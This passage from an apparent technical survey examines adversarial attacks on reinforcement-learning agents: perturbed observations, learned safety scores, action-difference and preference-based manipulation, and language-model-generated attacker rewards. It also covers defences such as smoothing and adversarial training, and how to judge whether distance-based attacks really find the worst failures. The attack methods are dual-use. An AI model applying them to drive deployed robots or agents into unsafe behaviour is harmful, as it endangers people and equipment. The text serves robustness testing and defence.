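Training a learner takes effort and requires a task reward. A simpler idea is to treat anything unusual as unsafe and steer the agent away from its recorded behaviour. The simplest of the three measures that Fan and colleagues tried adds up how far each observed number is from its recorded average, in standard deviations:

$$D(s)=\sum_i\Big(\frac{s_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\Big)^2 .$$

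Another measure, the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for numbers that tend to vary together. The third is the distance from a state to the most similar recorded states.

All three measure how unusual a state is but not whether it is dangerous. Suppose the recorded speeds in CarRun, where the speed limit is 1.5, average 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A car that brakes to 1.2 is then four standard deviations from the average, while a car going 1.55 is only three. An attacker who maximises deviation would therefore make the car brake rather than speed. The learned score avoids this mistake if speeding benefits the learner and braking does not.

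Attacking with the learned score caused more safety cost than attacking with the best of the three measures in 9 of the 12 Bullet conditions. The three exceptions were the conditions in which the attack had already done worse than noise. The safety costs at $\varepsilon=0.10$ show how much of the effect can come from deviation alone. The noise figures come from the ablation, which used 20 episodes per condition.

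| Task | Uniform noise | Best measure of deviation | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 39.1 | 62.6 | 96.8 |
| CarRun | 34.0 | 32.3 | 58.5 |
| DroneCircle | 11.7 | 17.8 | 43.2 |

Steering away from normal behaviour worked clearly better than noise on CarCircle but no better on CarRun. These measures need only the recordings and no reward, so they are closer to a true substitute for reward than the learned score is. However, the imitation policy in this experiment came from the learner, which had trained on task rewards.

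### Recordings of a different agent

The attacker may not need recordings of the victim. Fan and colleagues used recordings of one agent to attack another trained separately on the same task. Across 11 pairs of agents and three budgets, the median attack caused 1.03 times as much safety cost as one based on the victim's own recordings. Attacks based on the other agent's recordings beat random noise in 25 of the 33 conditions, compared with 19 for attacks based on the victim's own.

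With more victims, the attack based on an agent's own recordings lost to noise about two times in five, which is a good deal worse than in the main results, where it won 12 times out of 15. Much of the trouble was in CarRun, where violations are so rare that the score sometimes failed to capture the constraint at all. Borrowed recordings fixed this for two agents, raising their safety costs at $\varepsilon=0.10$ from 4.9 to 102.4 and from 0 to 129.8. An attacker whose first set of recordings is uninformative can therefore try another, but would need a way to notice the failure without seeing the true safety cost.

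The transfer failed in one direction for one DroneRun pair, and nobody has tested it with recordings from a different task or from an environment with different physics.

### Changing the action as much as possible

The learned-score attack made a small physical robot leave an indoor track in 17 of 19 driving segments. The robot never left the track in 5 segments with random noise of the same size, or in 20 segments with no disturbance. Leaving the track ends the segment and carries a reward penalty, so the attack must have lowered the return too.

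The robot test also included a proper rival with the same access, which the simulations lacked. This was an attack that needs no information about the task at all. It looks for the false reading that changes the agent's action the most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid s+\delta)\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the policy's choices with the true reading and with the false one. Zhang and colleagues proposed this method, usually called maximal action difference, and the simplest of the BadWAM attacks uses the same idea.

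This objective ignores whether a change in action moves the agent toward the unsafe state. The agent on a line takes an action of $-0.5$ times its reading, so altering the reading by $+0.4$ or $-0.4$ changes the action by 0.2 in opposite directions. From $x=1$, the first alteration moves the agent to 0.3 and the second to 0.7, but both score the same under the objective. An attacker that picks between them at random will sometimes push the agent away from the unsafe state at 5 and undo its own progress.

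When the attacker had only an imitation of the robot's policy, two versions of the action-change attack drove the robot off the track in 10 of 25 segments, compared with 17 of 19 for the learned score. With access to the real policy, the learned score and the one version of the action-change attack tested each succeeded in all 5 segments. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an attacker with full access may not need a safety score just to make a robot fail, although the score helped when the attacker had only an imitation.

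### Rewards built from the ways a task can fail

Action change ignores the task. An attacker who knows the task can instead list the ways it might go wrong. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* does this for shared environments, where the attacker controls bystander agents that take no part in the victims' task but can get in their way. It names two "failure paths", damage to the victims and delay to their task, and rewards the attacker with a weighted sum of the two.

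An attack based on distance to unsafe states does not account for delay. In one of the test games, a single unit has to destroy 30 enemies within a limited number of steps, and it can fail by running out of time without coming near a dangerous state.

At the end of each training episode, the attacker learns the victims' condition and whether they succeeded, but it doesn't see their rewards, observations or actions. Because a single result per episode gives little guidance, a neural network with a memory of past observations learns to divide it into step-by-step rewards that add up to the right total. The attack cut the victims' success rate from 100 to 10 percent in one game, from 100 to 12 percent on a simulated highway, and from 72 to 28 percent at a simulated intersection. Someone has to set the weights by hand for each task, so the method needs about as much judgement as choosing an unsafe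 state.

Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, use a language model to write the attacker's reward. The model receives a description of the task and proposes several rewards, and the attacker trains briefly on each. A second model picks the most effective one, and the first uses the results to write better candidates. In a simulated sumo match, the resulting rewards include bonuses for destabilising the opponent, which is close to rewarding the attacker for steering it towards a fall.

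### Choosing the behaviour instead of the state

A tester may care more about what an agent does than where it ends up. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RAT* that reward is "too generic" to express complex safety requirements, so attacks that only lower it can miss the failures that matter. In their example, a robot collects coins in a place that also contains a bomb. An attacker who minimises reward keeps the robot away from the coins and ignores the bomb.

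An attacker who minimises return can prefer a harmless outcome to a dangerous one even if touching the bomb reduces the robot's reward. Suppose there are ten coins and touching the bomb ends the episode. A robot that gets no coins has a return of 0, while one that collects three and then hits the bomb has a return of 3, so the attacker prefers the first outcome. Low reward and danger are therefore different goals, but reward can still be a reasonable measure for a tester who wants to know how badly the agent can do at its task.

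Bai and colleagues replace the reward with human preferences. A person looks at pairs of short clips and says which is closer to the wanted behaviour. From these answers the attacker fits an estimated reward $\hat r$, under the assumption that a person prefers clip 0 to clip 1 with probability

$$\frac{e^{\hat R_0}}{e^{\hat R_0}+e^{\hat R_1}},$$

where $\hat R_0$ and $\hat R_1$ are the totals of $\hat r$ over the two clips. If the totals are 2 and 1, the predicted probability is 73 percent. The attacker trains a policy on the estimated reward, then learns to alter the victim's observations so that the victim acts as that policy would. A further network gives more weight to the moments that matter most for success.

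RAT had the highest success rate in 7 of 8 robot-arm settings, even compared with attacks that received the true reward for the wanted behaviour. In the eighth, closing a window, RAT succeeded 72.5 percent of the time, while an attack with the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time.

Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, point out that RAT needs the victim's parameters, and use demonstrations instead. Like the learned safety score, their method trains a network to tell two sets of behaviour apart, but it rewards the attacker for making the victim's behaviour harder to distinguish from recordings of the behaviour the attacker wants. The attacker treats the victim as part of the environment, feeding it false readings and observing what follows, so it needs many runs with the victim but no access to the victim's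 parameters. One version doesn't need to see the victim's actions either.

The tests used pairs of opposite tasks, such as opening and closing a window. Under attack, a robot arm trained to open the window scored 3,962 at closing it, compared with 4,543 for a policy trained to close it. An arm trained to close the window scored only 566 out of a possible 4,508 at opening it. Opening a drawer and locking a door were also difficult for every attack tested, including those with access to the reward for the task the attacker wanted. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to the large difference between the victim's normal behaviour and the behaviour the attacker wanted. An attack with a small budget can exaggerate the agent's existing tendencies far more easily than it can produce unfamiliar behaviour.

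The attack used 20 demonstrations and worked almost as well with four. The demonstrations came from a policy trained on the reward for the target task, although Yamabe and colleagues suggest that attackers could demonstrate the behaviour themselves.

| What the attacker optimises | What it must know or collect about the task | What it needs from the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Change in action | Nothing | The policy or an imitation of it |
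| Distance from normal behaviour | Recordings of safe behaviour | Nothing more, given a good imitation |
| Learned safety score | Safe recordings and task rewards from a matching environment | Nothing more, and the recordings can show another agent |
| Damage and delay | The ways the task can fail, and a weight for each | Its condition and success after each training episode |
| Human preferences | Judgements on pairs of clips | The policy's parameters |
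| Similarity to demonstrations | Recordings of the wanted behaviour | Many runs with false readings |

### Do defences depend on what the attacker wants?

Adversarial training exposes an agent to attacks while it learns, to help it cope with them later. In tests by Fan and colleagues, it protected agents well against random noise, cutting the safety cost on CarCircle from 48 to between 0.1 and 15. But the learned-score attack still produced costs of 65 to 72, compared with 97 for an undefended agent. On DroneRun, the three adversarially trained agents did worse than the undefended one, with costs of 108 to 259 compared with 66.

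Penalising an agent during training for changing its action when its reading changes slightly was much more effective. The best version of this defence, known as smoothing, reduced the cost from 97 to 0.8 on CarCircle, from 43 to 10 on DroneCircle and from 66 to 0 on DroneRun. However, one defended drone earned less than half its usual return on DroneRun even without an attack. These results come from a single trained agent per defence and task.

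Yamabe and colleagues found the same pattern with a different attack. Adversarial training barely reduced the attacker's score at closing the window, from 4,505 to 4,270 at best for one well-known method, while smoothing cut it to 485. They also proved that, whatever behaviour the attacker wants, its gain is limited by how much false readings can change the agent's actions, especially early in an episode. This helps explain the difference, and it means a defender can reduce the risk without guessing the attacker's goal.

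Following this result, they relaxed the penalty later in the episode, which raised performance without an attack by 28 percent on average. The relaxed version usually protected the agent about as well as uniform smoothing, but in the drawer-closing task the attacker scored 4,860 against it and only 4 against uniform smoothing.

The owner of the recordings could also try to spoil them before release. Fan and colleagues tested this by adding noise or mixing in episodes of random behaviour. On DroneCircle, this weakened the attack in 14 of 15 conditions but also made the recordings much less useful for honest imitation. On DroneRun, however, the spoiled recordings made the attack between 2.4 and 25 times as damaging at the smaller budgets.

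Some agents were harder to attack because they kept a larger safety margin. On CarRun, agents trained with a more cautious algorithm drove more slowly and earned 7 to 15 percent less reward than the standard agent. They committed no violations at attack budgets up to 0.10. At 0.20, their safety costs were between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the standard agent.

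## When does distance mislead even though the unsafe state is costly?

Even when reaching the unsafe state would deprive the agent of most of its return, an attacker who minimises distance may never get the agent there, or may overlook a worse outcome elsewhere. This can happen in several ways, and a tester can check for each.

### Close in space, far in time

Suppose a warehouse robot is driving along a corridor. The top of a staircase is 0.3 metres away on the other side of a wall, but the only door is 20 metres further on. An attacker who minimises the straight-line distance to the stairs holds the robot against the wall. To reach the stairs, the robot would have to go through the door, which would first increase the distance to about 20 metres. An attacker who only makes moves that reduce this distance never steers the robot there.

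Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, measured how much this matters for an agent that plans its own route. In their *TwoRoom* task, the agent must pass through a doorway to reach a goal in the other room. One of the planners they tested searches through action sequences much as the luring attack on Atari agents does. They scored the predicted end states either by straight-line distance to the goal in the world model's internal coordinates or by a learned estimate of the steps remaining.

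| World model and task length | Success with straight-line distance | Success with estimated steps |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, 25 steps | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| LeWorldModel, 100 steps | 13.3% | 73.0% |
| PLDM, 25 steps | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| PLDM, 100 steps | 52.0% | 49.3% |

Straight-line distance did worst on the longer task with the first world model. The last row shows that estimating the steps does not always help.

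*Learning Temporal Distances* (2024) treats the distance between two states as the difficulty of getting from one to the other. If chance plays no part, this is proportional to the shortest travel time. The distance can depend on direction. For example, a robot can fall over in half a second but need a minute to get up, or never manage it. Sommer and Schilling show that no symmetric distance can represent this asymmetry exactly. An attacker needs only the time from the present state to the unsafe one.

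To check for this problem, a tester can start the agent in many different states, steer it towards the unsafe state, and count the steps it takes to get there. If distance is a good guide, the closest states should take the fewest steps. A rank correlation measures how well the two orderings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Bohlinger and Peters (2026) made a similar comparison in *ChronoSRL* with a simulated four-legged robot, which they started in every free cell of a maze and sent to the same goal. Their distance, which they had trained to match travel times, had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the number of steps the robot needed. Without that training, distance and steps had no clear positive relation.

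An attacker could use a learned travel time as the distance, but would have trouble getting the data to learn it from. Bohlinger and Peters learn travel times from the agent's own runs, and a safe agent hardly ever reaches an unsafe state. When a run does not reach a goal, their training pushes the estimated travel time to that goal up to at least about 1,000 steps. An attacker who learned from a safe agent's runs would therefore probably find all unsafe states about equally far away. Runs from a clumsy or already disturbed agent would be more useful.

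Travel time also leaves out reliability. Bohlinger and Peters found that a policy that simply followed their learned distance did not learn at all, because the distance does not reflect how often an attempt succeeds. An attacker who relied on it might likewise keep trying to cause a quick fall even if the attempts rarely succeed.

### The choice of units

Suppose we describe a walking robot by its torso height in metres and its speed in metres per second. The unsafe state is (0, 0), where the robot has fallen and is not moving.

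| State | Height and speed | Distance to the unsafe state | Distance with height in centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | (1.2, 0) | 1.2 | 120 |
| Falling | (0.2, 2.0) | 2.01 | 20.1 |

If height is measured in metres, the robot is closer to the unsafe state when it is standing safely than when it is about to hit the floor. An attacker who chose between these two states by distance would keep the robot standing. Changing only the unit of height to centimetres reverses the order.

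Sommer and Schilling prove a more general result about world models that predict perfectly. Unless two goals lie along the same line from a state, one can stretch such a model's internal coordinates to make either goal the closer one, by as large a ratio as one likes, and the model still predicts perfectly. The same argument works for two states and one unsafe state, so an attacker who measures distance inside a world model can't take the model's accuracy as evidence that its distances are meaningful.

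A robot at (0.6, 0) is closer to the fallen state than one at (1.2, 0) in any units, because its gap is smaller in height and no larger in speed. But when one state is closer in height and the other in speed, the choice of units can change which is closer overall.

Safety rules have the same weakness. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, consider the rule that a car must be going faster than 20 kilometres per hour whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The margin at each moment is

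$$\max(4000-\text{rpm},\ \text{speed}-20),$$

and the car breaks the rule when both terms are negative. At 3,000 revolutions and 50 kilometres per hour the terms are 1,000 and 30, so the margin is 1,000. Slowing the car has no effect on it until the engine passes 3,970 revolutions. A search that follows the margin gets no guidance about speed until then, and expressing engine speed in revolutions per hour would make this worse.

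Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini test whether a search depends on units by multiplying one of the simulated system's outputs by a factor between 0.01 and 1,000 and adjusting the constants in the rule to match. The rule means the same thing each time, so a search that succeeds with some factors and consistently fails with others depends on the units. Their method works on one part of the rule at a time, chosen based on the proportion by which each part's margin has already fallen. That proportion has no units, and rescaling barely affected the method's results. A tester can apply the same check to a distance attack by rescaling each coordinate in turn and seeing whether the attack makes the agent do something different.

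### When the best next step prevents a later fall

The attack by Pham and colleagues looks one step ahead. Suppose an attacker wants a standing robot's torso on the floor and can make the robot either bend its knees, which lowers the torso at once, or shift its weight to one side, which at first leaves the torso at the same height.

| Step | Torso height after bending the knees | Torso height after shifting weight |
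|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Measured by distance after one step, bending the knees is 0.2 metres better for the attacker. But a crouching robot is hard to topple, so an attacker that chooses the best next step makes a fall less likely.

Sometimes the attacker even has to help the agent at first. Imagine a robot that can stop and collect 5 points, or go on to a room where one choice earns 10 and the other earns nothing. It goes on 90 percent of the time and then chooses correctly 60 percent of the time, for an expected return of 5.9. Suppose the attacker can shift the first probability by 10 percentage points and the second by 30. Making the better choice less likely in both places gives

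$$0.8\times(0.3\times10)+0.2\times5=3.4 .$$

If the attacker instead ensures that the robot goes on, and then interferes in the room, the return falls to 3. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) studies a common type of attack that always lowers the probability of the agent's best action, and proves that for some tasks and policies, no attack that is optimal by this objective minimises the return. An attacker who minimises the next distance can make the same mistake, because the robot may first have to move away from the unsafe state to reach the place where it is most vulnerable.

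A tester can check whether a one-step prediction horizon is too short by repeating the attack with predictions of 5, 10 and 20 steps. It is too short if the attacks with longer predictions cause failures that the one-step attack did not.

Control engineers have a way to put the future into the target itself. *CrossSafe* (2026) distinguishes failure states from the backward reachable set, the states from which the system will eventually fail whatever policy it follows. Let $h(s)$ be a safety margin that is negative in failure states, and let

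$$V(s)=\sup_{\pi}\ \inf_{t\ge0}\ h(s_t)$$

be the lowest margin along the run that starts at $s$, under the policy $\pi$ that keeps this lowest margin as high as possible. The backward reachable set is where $V(s)<0$. For the unstable agent on a line, whose motor can't overcome the outward drift beyond 0.5, the margin is $h=5-|x|$. At $x=0.51$ the margin is still 4.49, but $V$ is already negative. An attacker who knew this would aim for 0.5 instead of 5.

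For a robot with many joints, this set is very hard to compute exactly, so researchers have used reinforcement learning to approximate it. The set also reflects what the best possible policy could do. The agent under attack has a fixed and probably worse policy, so it may be unable to recover even from states outside the set.

### The smallest distance did not do the most damage

Pham and colleagues tried several ways of choosing victims. A greedy attacker works out the best alteration for every possible set of victims at each step, then picks the set that gives the smallest predicted distance. In most cases, this did less damage than disturbing the best fixed set of agents. Their own method uses a neural network that takes the team's state and gives each agent a weight. The attacker adjusts the weights and the alteration together by following the gradient of the same distance, then disturbs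 the agents with the largest weights.

In HalfCheetah (6x1) at $\varepsilon=0.05$, learned selection reduced the team's reward 35 percent more than greedy selection, which picks the victims with the smallest distance, and 33 percent more than disturbing the same agents throughout. In Ant (4x2), it reduced reward by up to 486 percent more than greedy selection, 267 percent more than random selection and 30 percent more than disturbing fixed agents. If those three figures come from the same budget, greedy selection reduced reward less on Ant than random selection did.

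Pham and colleagues present these results as evidence for their selection method. The results also suggest that distance and return can disagree, although they do not test the proxy directly and Pham and colleagues do not draw this inference. The greedy attacker compares every set of victims, so apart from imperfections in the search, its predicted next distance should be at least as small as the learned method's, yet it reduced reward by less.

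There are two other possible explanations. The greedy attacker minimises a predicted distance, which may have been wrong. It also minimises only the next distance, so it may have ended up further from the unsafe state over the whole run, in which case the problem is the short horizon rather than distance itself. Measuring how close the robots actually came to the unsafe state under each method would help separate these explanations.

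### Losses far from every named state

Suppose a tester names two unsafe states for a delivery robot, a fall and a collision. False sensor readings could also make the robot turn on the spot in the middle of an empty room. It would then deliver nothing all day while staying as far as possible from both unsafe states.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) shows how much loss an attack can miss. In its example, an earlier attack that researchers had considered strong made a simulated agent stop moving, which cut its reward to less than a tenth of the normal amount but left it positive. A second attack, trained by reinforcement learning to minimise the agent's reward, made it move away from its goal and earn a large negative reward. The earlier attack did not use distance to a target state, but an attack aimed at zero velocity, like those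 on HalfCheetah and Ant, would tend to miss the same loss.

Distance can also lead a tester to the same failure repeatedly. Adaptive stress testing searches for failures in systems such as self-driving cars and flight software. It uses what *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) calls the miss distance, a measure of how close a simulated run came to a chosen failure. A run that ends without the failure scores minus its miss distance, so near misses score higher than distant ones. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report that the method tends to find the same types of failure, often ones that the car could not have avoided. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found more varied failures.

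A tester can find what a distance attack misses by running a search that does not use distance. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing the road. Their search returns to states it has already visited and explores further from there. It found failures without using the distance between car and pedestrian, including in scenarios that other reinforcement-learning methods could not solve. The tester can then plot each run's return against its closest approach to the named states. The attack would have missed the runs with a low return and a large distance.

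### When a crash raises the return

In a task where each step gives a reward of −1, an agent that lasts 1,000 steps has a return of −1,000. If an attacker makes it crash at step 200, its return is −200. The attack has reached the unsafe state but raised the return by 800.

The crash lowers the return only if its penalty exceeds 800. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of about 99 is enough, because the 800 steps that the crash avoids would have come late and lowered the discounted return by only 13.4. Adding 2 to the reward for every step would also make the crash lower the return, from 1,000 for a full run to 200. In a task where every episode has the same length, adding a constant does not change how runs compare.

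During training, this effect can make an agent learn to end its own episodes. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls it termination bias. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that isolates it. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. If a tester labels the third state unsafe, a distance attack behaves identically in both tasks, but it lowers the return in the first and raises it in the second.

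Recording each episode's length alongside its return can reveal this problem. If shorter episodes have higher returns, ending early may be sparing the agent penalties. Total safety cost can mislead in the same way. In the DroneCircle experiment by Fan and colleagues, more early endings reduced the total cost even though the violation rate rose.

### When the dynamics model predicts well and steers badly

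Even with a good target and a sensible distance, the attacker depends on a dynamics model. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) found in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that how well a model predicts the next state can be a poor guide to how useful it is for control.

One study compared dynamics models that agents use to plan their actions, 1,000 for the cart and pole and 2,400 for the half-cheetah. It scored each model by the likelihood it assigned to observed transitions. Agents tended to earn more reward when their models scored higher on transitions from expert runs, but there was no clear trend when the transitions came from across the whole state space.

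Lambert and colleagues then tried to lower the reward an agent earned with a good cart-pole model while keeping the model's likelihood high. They adjusted only its last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters. The reward fell from 176 to 98, and the likelihood improved slightly. In an example they plot, the plans made with the original and adjusted models look much alike except around one step, where a small change in the model greatly affected the result.

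This need not conflict with the finding by Pham and colleagues that a crude dynamics model was enough for their attack on Ant. In a model's average error, a thousand unimportant transitions outweigh the one that decides whether the pole falls. A model can therefore be wrong at that moment despite a low average error, and a crude model can still predict the direction of an action's effect. Lambert and colleagues searched deliberately for a bad model, so their result shows that such models exist, not that ordinary training often produces them.

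An attacker should therefore test whether the alterations chosen using the model bring the agent closer to the unsafe state. In a simulator, the attacker can save the state, run one step from it with the alteration and one without, and compare the resulting distances. If the alteration helps in only about half of these trials, the model gives no useful guidance, however low its prediction error.

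Lambert and colleagues improved control, at least when data was scarce, by giving more weight in training to transitions near the best path. Training only on points very close to that path made control worse. For an attacker, the equivalent data would come from runs that approach the unsafe state and are varied enough to cover the agent's attempts to recover.

### How to test the proxy

A tester can't detect all of these problems from a single number, so they should record the distance, return, safety cost, violation rate (the share of steps with a violation) and episode length for every attack. Here are some invented results for a robot that receives a reward of about 1 per step.

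| Attack | Closest approach | Return | Safety cost | Violation rate | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 1,000 |
| A | 0.5 | 950 | 0 | 0% | 1,000 |
| B | 0.0 | 300 | 6 | 2% | 310 |
| C | 2.8 | 200 | 0 | 0% | 1,000 |

Attack A brings the robot close to the unsafe state without much effect. Attack B makes it crash, which shows more in the episode length than in the safety cost. Attack C makes it turn in circles, far from danger. A high safety cost with no drop in return would suggest a tempting problem, in which unsafe behaviour earns more reward.

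The tester should then rank the attacks by distance and by return. From most to least effective, the order is B, A, C by distance and C, B, A by return, a rank correlation of −0.5. A tester who kept only the best attack by distance would report a worst return of 300, even though attack C achieved 200 within the same budget. This gap matters more than the rank correlation, and it can differ greatly between two proxies with the same correlation.

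Ranking only compares the attacks the tester has tried, and all of them might be weak. Where the reward is available, even if only as a score from a simulator, the tester should also run a reward-aware attack, such as the trained one that made an agent move away from its goal. If this attack does much more damage, the distance attack has missed some of the possible damage. If it does less, its training may have gone badly, as it probably did for the reward-aware baseline in HalfCheetah (6x1). The tester's best estimate of the worst case is the lowest return under any of the attacks.

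### What a failed attack shows

Let $J(\delta)$ be the agent's expected return under an attack $\delta$. Whatever the distance attack achieves,

$$\min_{\delta}J(\delta)\ \le\ J(\delta_{\text{dist}}),$$

where the minimum is over all attacks within the budget. A successful attack shows that the agent can do at least this badly. An unsuccessful one leaves the left side unknown, since the cause might be the target, the units, the horizon, the dynamics model or a search that got stuck, and not the agent's robustness.

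Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, show how much the result can depend on the search. They tested simulated humanoids trained to stand without falling, and varied the posture in which each episode began rather than altering observations. A typical agent, trained for 300,000 episodes, fell about once in 110,000 random tests. Even 300,000 random tests, as many as its training episodes, would have a 6.5 percent chance of showing no fall. They also compared 50 versions of the agent from different stages of training. Random testing gave no basis for choosing among 36 of them, because none of those fell.

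They then trained a network to predict which starting postures lead to falls. The finished agent falls too rarely to provide enough training data, so they used data from earlier, weaker versions of it. Searching with this network found a fall after a median of 33 episodes. They also tried restarting the agent from every posture that had made it fall during training. This often worked better than random testing, but it found no falls for one agent, because that agent had learned to handle those postures but not all the others. An agent trained to resist attacks towards one unsafe state could pass a distance test for the same reason.

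If an attack causes no failures in $N$ independent episodes, then with 95 percent confidence the rate at which it causes failures is below about $3/N$, or 0.3 percent for 1,000 episodes. That limit applies only to this attack, with its target and budget, under the tested conditions, so another attack might still cause a failure in every episode.

When an attack fails, it helps to run it on an agent known to be weak, such as an early version of the one being tested. If the attack fails there too, the problem is probably in the attack. If it succeeds there, the finished agent is better at resisting that attack. To rule out every attack within the budget, the tester would need a proof about the policy, like the limit that Yamabe and colleagues proved on an attacker's gain.
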